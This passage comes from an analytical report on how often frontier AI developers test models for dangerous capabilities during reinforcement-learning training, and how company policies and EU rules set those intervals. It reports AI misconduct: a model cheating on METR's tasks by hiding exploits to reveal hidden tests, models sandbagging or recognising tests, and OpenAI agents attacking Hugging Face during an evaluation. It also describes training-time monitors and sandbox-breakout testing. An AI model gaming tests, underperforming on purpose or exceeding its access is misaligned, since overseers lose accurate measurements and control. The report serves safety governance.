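The developer must also choose the quantity that k multiplies, such as GPU-hours or training steps. In the Berkeley team's mathematics run, the fitted B for the 2025 AIME was 1.71 when the team plotted scores against GPU-hours and 3.05 when it plotted them against training steps. Because the answers grew longer, doubling the steps more than doubled the GPU-hours. By the formula, doubling the GPU-hours could add at most 29% of the range, and doubling the steps could add at most 48%. A rule to test at every doubling therefore allows much larger gains between tests if it counts steps.

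### Adding up the action threshold

The gain between tests is only one of the ways in which a model can pass the capability threshold unseen. The developer can subtract an allowance for each of them:

action threshold = capability threshold − (gain between tests + gain while the test runs + error in the fitted curve + sampling error + elicitation gap)

Suppose the example model's score is its success rate at breaking into software systems, and the capability threshold is 50%. The model reaches that threshold after about 17,300 GPU-hours, or nine days on 80 GPUs. With k = 1.5, its score rises by at most 8 percentage points between tests.

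How much capability a model gains during a test depends on how long the test takes and whether training continues. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives typical durations. Automated benchmarks take days. For a model near a threshold, testing for a specific skill that an attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings need following up.

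Two weeks of training on 80 chips uses about 27,000 GPU-hours. If the example model scored 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours and kept training during a two-week test, it would score 57% by the time the result arrived. The developer therefore has to pause training during a long test or use a short one. If the last clean test took place at C GPU-hours, the next one starts at k × C, and training uses another T GPU-hours while it runs, the effective interval multiple is k + T/C. Training uses 1,920 GPU-hours during a one-day automated test, which raises the largest gain in the example from 8 points to 11.

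The fitted curve may also be wrong. If the true ceiling were 62% instead of 60%, which is within Khatri and colleagues' margin of error, and B were 2.44 instead of 2, the largest gain would be 14 points instead of 11, so the allowance for this error is 3 points.

Sampling error is the chance variation in a score based on a limited number of tasks. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent tasks. For 100 tasks at a success rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points. A model will score at least 5 points too low about one time in six, so a developer who wanted 95% confidence would allow for an error of 8 points. With ten attempts at the same success rate, as many as in AISI's tests of complete attacks, the standard deviation is 16 points.

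*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises evaluators to collect a larger sample whenever the confidence interval around a score overlaps the threshold. If a model scored 45% and the threshold were 50%, evaluators would need about 400 tasks for the score to fall two standard errors below the threshold.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got out of the model and what a determined user could get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes sufficient elicitation a condition of the whole method, because tests can't otherwise measure whether a model has reached a threshold. There is no standard figure for the gap. The example uses 8 points, the amount that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's small model gained in mathematics from an instruction to reconsider its answer. The gap could be larger, since one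 setting on Ring-Zero's finished model made a difference of more than 20 points.

Developers can also express the gap as a multiple of compute. Eli and Joel, in a preliminary write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match what better tools, prompts or fine-tuning add to a finished model. If such improvements were equivalent to doubling RL compute, the example model would perform at 52% when its measured score was 40%. The measure fits the interval formula well because the developer can multiply k by it. But Eli and Joel call their estimates very rough and consider the current data insufficient. Their measure also refers to training compute in general, and doubling that may improve performance much less or more than doubling RL compute.

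The table adds up the allowances for this schedule and for a tighter one, in which the developer tests more often, uses more tasks and pauses training during each test.

| Allowance | k = 1.5, 100 tasks, training continues | k = 1.22, 400 tasks, training paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gain between tests | 8 | 4 |
| Gain while the test runs | 3 | 0 |
| Error in the fitted curve | 3 | 1 |
| Sampling error | 5 | 2.5 |
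| Elicitation gap | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 15.5 |
| Action threshold | 23% | 34.5% |

The model started at 20%, so under the looser schedule it reaches the 23% action threshold after about 2,850 GPU-hours, a day and a half into the run. The developer would have to act more than a week before the model crosses the real threshold. The tighter schedule delays action until about 7,500 GPU-hours, or nearly four days, but it needs 21 tests instead of 10 and more than eight times as many task attempts.

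With k = 2 and 100 tasks, the action threshold would fall to about 17%, below the starting score, so the developer would need the stronger safeguards before RL began. Some developers already work in roughly this way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may put in place safeguards sufficient for the whole range of possible results, then run detailed tests alongside a limited release.

Adding every allowance in full is pessimistic, because it assumes the worst case for all of them at once. Errors in the curve and in sampling are independent and can go in either direction, so it is reasonable to combine their allowances of 3 and 5 points as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.8 points instead of 8. This raises the first action threshold from 23% to about 25%. The gain between tests and the elicitation gap do not cancel in this way, because both always make the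 last score an underestimate of the model's capability.

Published advice on margins is much simpler. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. If experts succeeded half the time at the break-in tasks, the threshold would be 25%. That is close to the result here, but only by coincidence, because a fixed fraction stays the same whether the developer tests every few hours or every few weeks.

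### When the score itself is uncertain

The sum treats the error in the score as modest, but for the most capable models that error can be much larger than all the other allowances combined.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In some tasks it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

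The result depends almost entirely on how the testers score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

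Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, one working week. The model is below it by METR's standard method, though the confidence interval just reaches it. Leaving out the cheating attempts puts the best estimate above the threshold, and counting them as successes puts it far above. No action threshold expressed in points could allow for a difference this large. For this kind of measure, the developer has to state the margin in doublings and decide how to treat cheating before the run starts. Scoring every checkpoint both ways would also help, because a widening gap between the two scores is a sign that neither can be trusted.

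METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it did not meet the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgement about one model, but as a general method it would defeat the purpose of a safety margin, which is to catch a model that has departed from the trend.

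Intervals can be wide for reasons other than cheating. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of 4.7 or more than two doublings. METR judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement that an earlier assessment of GPT-5 had anticipated. That assessment had covered further incremental development of similar models, which amounts to a qualitative safety margin. METR checked that nothing critical to the risk had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to. A developer can use the same conditions to decide whether a curve fitted to one run still applies to the next.

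### A skill that is still at zero

This arithmetic does not work for a skill that the model does not yet have. If every test score so far is zero, a curve with its midpoint just ahead fits the data as well as one with its midpoint a thousand times further on, or one whose ceiling is zero, so the developer cannot estimate A, B or Cmid.

Assuming a typical B does not help either. With B = 2 and a ceiling of 100%, a developer would expect a gain of at most 33 percentage points in any doubling, far less than the jump in the DELTA experiment.

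In the toy model of the wait, a model that starts at a success rate of 0.1% needs about 1,000 time units to reach 10%, but the steepest 10 points of the climb take only about 1.6 units. Keeping the gain between tests to at most 10 points would therefore require a test every time compute grew by 0.16%, or about 2,600 tests between 1,500 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

For such a skill, the safety margin therefore has to come from safeguards already in place or from the earlier signs inside the network and in partial results.

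*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments, because the best achievable performance in its game benchmark did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. Values of A and B measured on mathematics are therefore a weak basis for scheduling evaluations in a new environment, even if the model already has some skill there.

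### Three ways to schedule the tests

The simplest schedule uses a fixed multiple, k. The developer chooses k before the run, books the testers and holds a full test each time compute has grown by that factor. The developer doesn't have to fit anything during the run, so a bad fit cannot delay a test. But if each full test takes two weeks, 21 of them take 42 weeks, while training on 80 chips from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes a little over seven weeks. Even three tests at k = 4 take six weeks, and in the worked example capability could still rise by 24 points between tests.

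Testing at fixed multiples also places many tests where the curve is nearly flat. The developer can avoid this by refitting the curve at every checkpoint and scheduling the next test for the point where the curve predicts the score will have risen by a set amount. In the worked example, about ten tests spaced 4 points apart would limit the gain between tests as well as 21 tests at fixed multiples, if the developer knew the curve exactly.

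The developer will not know it exactly, but this matters less when the steps are short. The two imaginary models described earlier have ceilings of 60% and 80% but almost the same score at 5,000 GPU-hours. A developer who assumed a ceiling of 60% when it was really 80% would expect a score of 32% at 6,500 GPU-hours and find 33%. If the next test were at 20,000 GPU-hours, they would expect 52% and find 64%. Refitting is useful because it replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each of which can be corrected with a new score.

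Refitting the curve, however, requires a supply of scores that only a fast automated test can provide. The *Frontier Capability Assessments* report also cautions that extrapolating a model's final capabilities from early training snapshots is difficult. A refitted curve is out of date as soon as the developer changes the reward, the training data or the length limit.

The schedule that uses the fewest resources is to run small automated tests throughout training and a full test only when one of them gives cause for concern. The Frontier Model Forum calls these small tests leading indicators. It reports that some developers have begun to build dashboards to follow them in real time, though this is not yet established practice. It also reports that some are exploring tasks with graduated difficulty or partial credit. It recommends looking more closely when a score is unexpectedly low, because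 the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps, which allows 74 tests at one per 100 steps. If the developer orders a full test whenever a score is more than two standard deviations above the forecast, a run that follows its forecast perfectly would still have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. At three standard deviations, the chance falls to about 10%. With 16,000 answers per test, three standard deviations is little more than one point, so the developer loses little by using the stricter rule. With 100 tasks per test, it is 15 points, which the developer would have to subtract from the action threshold.

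The more serious weakness is that an indicator may not track the capability that matters. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, also argues that test frequency should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, since by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. It scored one developer at 10% for evaluation frequency because the developer referred to a "safety buffer" without defining it and tied some of its testing to meaningful new capabilities or increases in performance.

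The table compares the schedules for the worked example, between 1,500 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Schedule | Full tests | Small automated tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple, k = 1.22 | 21 | none | A jump between two tests |
| Fixed multiple, k = 4 | 3 | none | Up to 24 points of ordinary progress, as well as a jump |
| Refitting at every checkpoint | about 10 | enough for a good fit | A skill still at zero, or the effect of a change in the recipe |
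| Small tests that trigger full ones | one per alarm | 74 | A skill that the small tests do not measure |

Because the schedules have different weaknesses, a developer should combine them. Small tests every 100 steps take little compute, and the developer can use their scores to refit the curve and schedule the next full test. A fixed maximum interval guarantees a full test even if no alarm has sounded, and every change to the reward, the data or the length limit also triggers one. In the worked example, a maximum interval of k = 4 adds at most three full tests to those scheduled from the curve or triggered by alarms.

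How much of this is necessary depends on the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so the developer can test for it close to release. But some capabilities can do harm during training. The model might act on its own in unanticipated ways or deceive its testers, or a well-equipped attacker might steal its weights. Skill at breaking into software belongs in this group, and for such skills the interval between tests during the run matters most.

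## Evaluation intervals in developers' policies and in regulation

The leading AI companies' first safety policies, published in 2023 and 2024, called for evaluations each time effective compute grew by a fixed multiple. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and post-training methods, so that equal amounts correspond to roughly equal capability. Anthropic has since dropped its multiple, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind now base their policies on capability levels.

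### The first rules and their revisions

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to track fine-tuning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the original wording.

The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the capability threshold. This buffer is an action threshold expressed in compute instead of points. If a model that passes a test would need six times its compute to reach the capability threshold, and the next test is due at four times, compute can grow by a further factor of 1.5 during that test before the model reaches the threshold.

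OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), promising tests at every doubling of effective compute during training runs. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes this rule, praises it, and compares it with Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's interval was the longest. In 2024 it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set the thresholds of its early-warning tests low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

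After a year, in October 2024, Anthropic extended the calendar interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold multiple. It said the three-month interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had used the extra time to improve elicitation.

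Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. In one domain, its tests were never designed to establish a buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capability improved "more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might be needed later. It wrote this a month after OpenAI launched o1, before RL had become a large part of training.

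Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no compute multiple and replaces the tests at fixed intervals with a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and those internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It may describe models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so an internal model that enters use just after the date it describes might not appear in a report for about seven months.

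Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for higher-risk models. It promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, and the commitment doesn't cover a model that is still in RL training and has no internal users yet.

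The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) centres on two capability levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, points out that the document doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests, which gives outsiders little basis for holding the company to a testing schedule. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. The news site AiNews links the accompanying expansion of scalable tests to more frequent model updates that depend less on major new training runs. That is a fair description of RL on an existing base model, and a good reason not to wait for compute to double before evaluating again.

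Google's framework has moved in the same direction. Version 2.0 used alert thresholds, which may lead to further assessment when a model reaches them. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the latest revision, the company has added Tracked Capability Levels, which start an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. These levels work like action thresholds. They don't determine when to test, because they still depend on someone measuring the model at the right moment.

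### The assumption of approximate continuity

Every interval rule assumes that a model can't become much more capable between two tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety calls the underlying idea approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually.

The assumption may well be true and still fail to protect a developer during RL, for two reasons.

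It concerns general capability, but a capability threshold usually concerns one skill. As in the 100-skill example, average performance can rise in a straight line even when each skill appears all at once. An interval rule relies on the stronger assumption that the dangerous skill itself grows smoothly. The DELTA puzzles are a counterexample, though a small and artificial one.

It also doesn't address inputs that grow quickly. RL compute can grow tenfold within days, but if the developer adds it to a much larger amount of pretraining compute, the total hardly changes. A developer watching the total would think inputs were growing gradually, even though RL compute, the input that mattered, was growing quickly.

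### What a multiple of total compute misses

Suppose a developer has used 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 0.01 on RL, then increases RL compute tenfold to 0.10. Total compute rises from 1.01 to 1.10, or by 9%, which is far from triggering a rule set at two or four times the total. But in the worked log-sigmoid example with B = 2, a tenfold rise in RL compute can account for up to 82% of the model's total gain in the run.

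The table shows how much RL compute could grow before each of the original multiples triggered a test, if the developer applied the multiple to raw total compute. RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute in the middle column and at 100% in the last column.

| Interval multiple on total compute | RL growth before a test, starting at 1% | RL growth before a test, starting at 100% |
|---|---|---|
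| 2 | 102 times | 3 times |
| 4 | 304 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 506 times | 11 times |

The problem shrinks as RL takes a larger share of compute, but it remains even when RL uses as much compute as pretraining. It was worst in the first generation of reasoning models. R1-Zero's RL run added under 4% to its pretraining compute, while its AIME score rose by 62 points. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share one base model, OpenAI could have trained all three without reaching four times the base model's compute, provided that RL used less than three times as much compute as pretraining.

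*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute to decide which models deserve regulatory attention, recommends counting only the large pretraining run, which leaves out RL. It argues that pretraining compute fits the known scaling laws and that measuring a model again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. This was sensible when fine-tuning was a small final step, but a count of pretraining compute can't trigger tests during RL because it stops growing before RL begins.

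A simple fix is to apply the multiple to RL compute alone. Doubling from 1% of pretraining compute then gives three tests, at 2%, 4% and 8%, before the run reaches 10%. The developer still has to add a test before RL starts, because RL compute starts at zero and can't be multiplied to set the next test.

### Why effective compute is hard to use during a run

None of the three companies wrote its rule for raw compute, so the table doesn't show that their rules would have failed. A true measure of effective compute would count RL as the extra pretraining compute that models without RL would need to match the trained model.

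Ord estimates that a millionfold rise in RL compute matches a hundredfold rise in pretraining compute. Since a million is a hundred cubed, the rise in RL compute is roughly the cube of the rise in effective compute. A rule that triggers at twice the effective compute would trigger after an eightfold rise in RL compute, a fourfold rule after a 64-fold rise, and a sixfold rule after a 216-fold rise.

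These distances are much shorter than those in the table, but they are still too long for a single run. On the worked curve, an eightfold rise can cover 78% of the model's total gain, and a 64-fold rise can cover 97%. Ord's line probably joins several runs, each steeper than the line, so a conversion based on it underestimates the effective compute gained within a run.

R1-Zero shows how large that error can be. On Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, its gain of 62 points corresponds to about 14,000 times more RL compute, or 24 times more effective compute. A fourfold rule should therefore have triggered two evaluations during the eight-day run. The comparison is loose because Ord measured his slope on OpenAI's models and the base models differ, but it suggests that developers who count only chips would miss tests that an accurate measure of effective compute would trigger.

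A developer who tries to keep such a count while training runs into several difficulties:

- The comparison needs models with far more pretraining and no RL. At the frontier nobody has them.
- The answer depends on the skill. In the Berkeley team's tests, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's planning score and lowered its tool-use score, so the same run added effective compute for one skill and removed it for the other.
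- Some gains use no extra compute. Khatri and colleagues raised a model's ceiling by nine points with a more precise number format, and the developer would learn what that was worth only after training further.
- The developer has to estimate effective compute from test scores, so the rule for deciding when to test already requires testing.

The last difficulty is manageable if fast automated tests supply the scores and the rule is used only to schedule the slow ones. But a skill that stays at zero adds nothing to the count until its score jumps. Effective compute for that skill then passes several multiples at once, so the rule triggers a test only after the jump has happened.

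In practice, companies estimate effective compute over long periods. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives the example of a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together raise effective compute ninefold. Such estimates are useful for comparing one year with the next but of little use for comparing checkpoints saved a few days apart.

### Calendar rules and short runs

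A calendar rule needs no conversion, and it accounts for improvements that a count of compute leaves out, such as better prompts and tools developed for an unchanged model. That is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind paired their compute multiples with a limit in months.

Testing every three or six months can miss a fast RL run entirely. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours, so 11 such runs could be done back to back between tests three months apart, and 22 between tests six months apart. Even Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take a little over seven weeks on 80 chips. If a developer tests a model one day and begins RL the next, the run could finish before the next scheduled test.

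A test before release would still detect the skill before the public could use it, but too late to address the dangers that arise during training.

The amount of progress in a month also changes. In a footnote, Anthropic uses the ninefold example to explain that doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold rise over the same period. If that period is a year, effective compute rises threefold in six months at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. Anthropic's original rule set the limit at a fourfold rise, which takes about seven and a half months at the normal rate and less than four months at the doubled rate. A six-month interval is therefore short enough at the normal rate but too long at the doubled one.

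### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have tested more often than their written intervals required. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes tests on six snapshots: an early one with little fine-tuning, two versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, two release candidates and the final model. Different snapshots scored highest in different fields, so testing only the final model would have missed the highest score in some fields. However, the snapshots marked stages of development, and the amount of RL compute between them could be large or small.

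OpenAI changed its practice after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company was carrying out smaller training runs and evaluations, and holding back its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

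Smaller runs are a reasonable way to look for bad behaviour, but they are less useful for predicting how capable the large run will make the model. This is because early scores can be consistent with very different maximum scores, and a smaller model's maximum may be lower.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of tool-using RL training and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

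This shortens the reaction time from days to about an hour, but for a different kind of problem, since the monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. A model that became very good at breaking into systems while solving only its assigned exercises might never set off an alert. Monitoring therefore limits the harm that an undetected skill can do during training, but detecting the skill still requires capability tests.

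Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that it is adding stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training. These safeguards are the first change described here to link protection directly to the stage in which RL takes place.

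OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the full standard aspirational because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

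The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model. They recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. They also ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and to set limits that block the run. Test recognition matters for any evaluation schedule because a model that recognises a test could score lower on purpose.

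The other account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval process. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for weaknesses in its argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw or other discovery may invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected training.

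That trigger depends on an event, and a capability may grow without producing one. A safety case written at the start of a run describes a model that the run then changes, so the developer still has to say how much further RL the case covers. The developer could use the interval calculation for this, stating in the safety case the highest score that the fitted curve allows up to a given amount of RL compute. The case would expire when the run reaches that amount or when the developer changes the recipe.

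By November OpenAI had described a system that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An RL run falls entirely within the research stage, so none of these reviews takes place during the run. Within that stage, OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, keeps frontier training off the live internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Evidence that a model behaves well is separate from evidence of what it could do if someone stole it.

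### Reasons for flexible timing and the objections

Developers have given practical reasons for moving away from fixed intervals. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, that its most accurate tests change often, and that the science of evaluation isn't yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The difficulty of fitting a curve to a new skill supports the last point, and the evidence was never precise enough to justify a buffer of exactly six.

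Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy adds the argument that if one company pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a stronger reason against promising to pause alone than against testing, because a quick automated test every few hundred GPU-hours delays a run very little. A company could therefore commit to a testing schedule even if it refused to commit to a response to bad results.

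Critics think flexible intervals make developers less accountable. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects to the 2024 wording, under which the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or a fourfold rise had occurred since the last full assessment. It prefers a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied in a comment that they did not understand the objection. The two wordings differ little if the checks are weekly. If the checks are two months apart, the gap between full assessments can grow to eight months, and an RL run could cross the fourfold threshold just after one check and continue until the next.

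Anthropic had admitted that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In the same exchange, the employee corrected this, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for it not to matter. That reasoning holds only while models are far from the thresholds, and the developer has to use the same tests to judge how far away they are. As a model gets closer, under-elicitation can hide that it has crossed a threshold.

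The policies as a whole have drawn similar criticism. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, judges the Anthropic and OpenAI policies worth encouraging but underspecified and not conservative enough. It also argues that voluntary commitments can't replace public policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It still argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

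GovAI's preference seems right for testing intervals, within limits. Everyone could see Anthropic's three-day delay under the old rule because the rule set a deadline. With a Risk Report every three to six months, the public can check whether the report appeared on time but not whether anyone tested the model in the middle of an RL run. A company that can't promise a fixed interval could still publish afterwards how much RL compute it used between tests.

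### European rules and proposals for legislation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra care, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A model can also stay below this threshold despite a large increase in RL compute, if pretraining makes up most of the total. For example, if a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of that amount, the total reaches only 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

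The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does not set a multiple of compute at which the models it covers must be re-evaluated. Signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, such as a length of time, an amount of training compute or a stage of development, and must justify their choice. A signatory could therefore choose to test at every doubling of RL compute, or pick a trigger that an RL run never reaches. How useful these tests are depends largely on whether the EU's AI Office asks signatories to justify their trigger points with a curve of capability gains during training.

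OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and depends on specific legal compute thresholds. The company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so OpenAI can respond to capability gains under its own rules even when the compute counted under the law barely increases, provided it follows those rules.

Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, would help most with the timing of tests. They could follow scores during a run and ask for a full test when the scores start rising faster or the training recipe changes.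 An auditor who visits every six months would see only the finished model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development.
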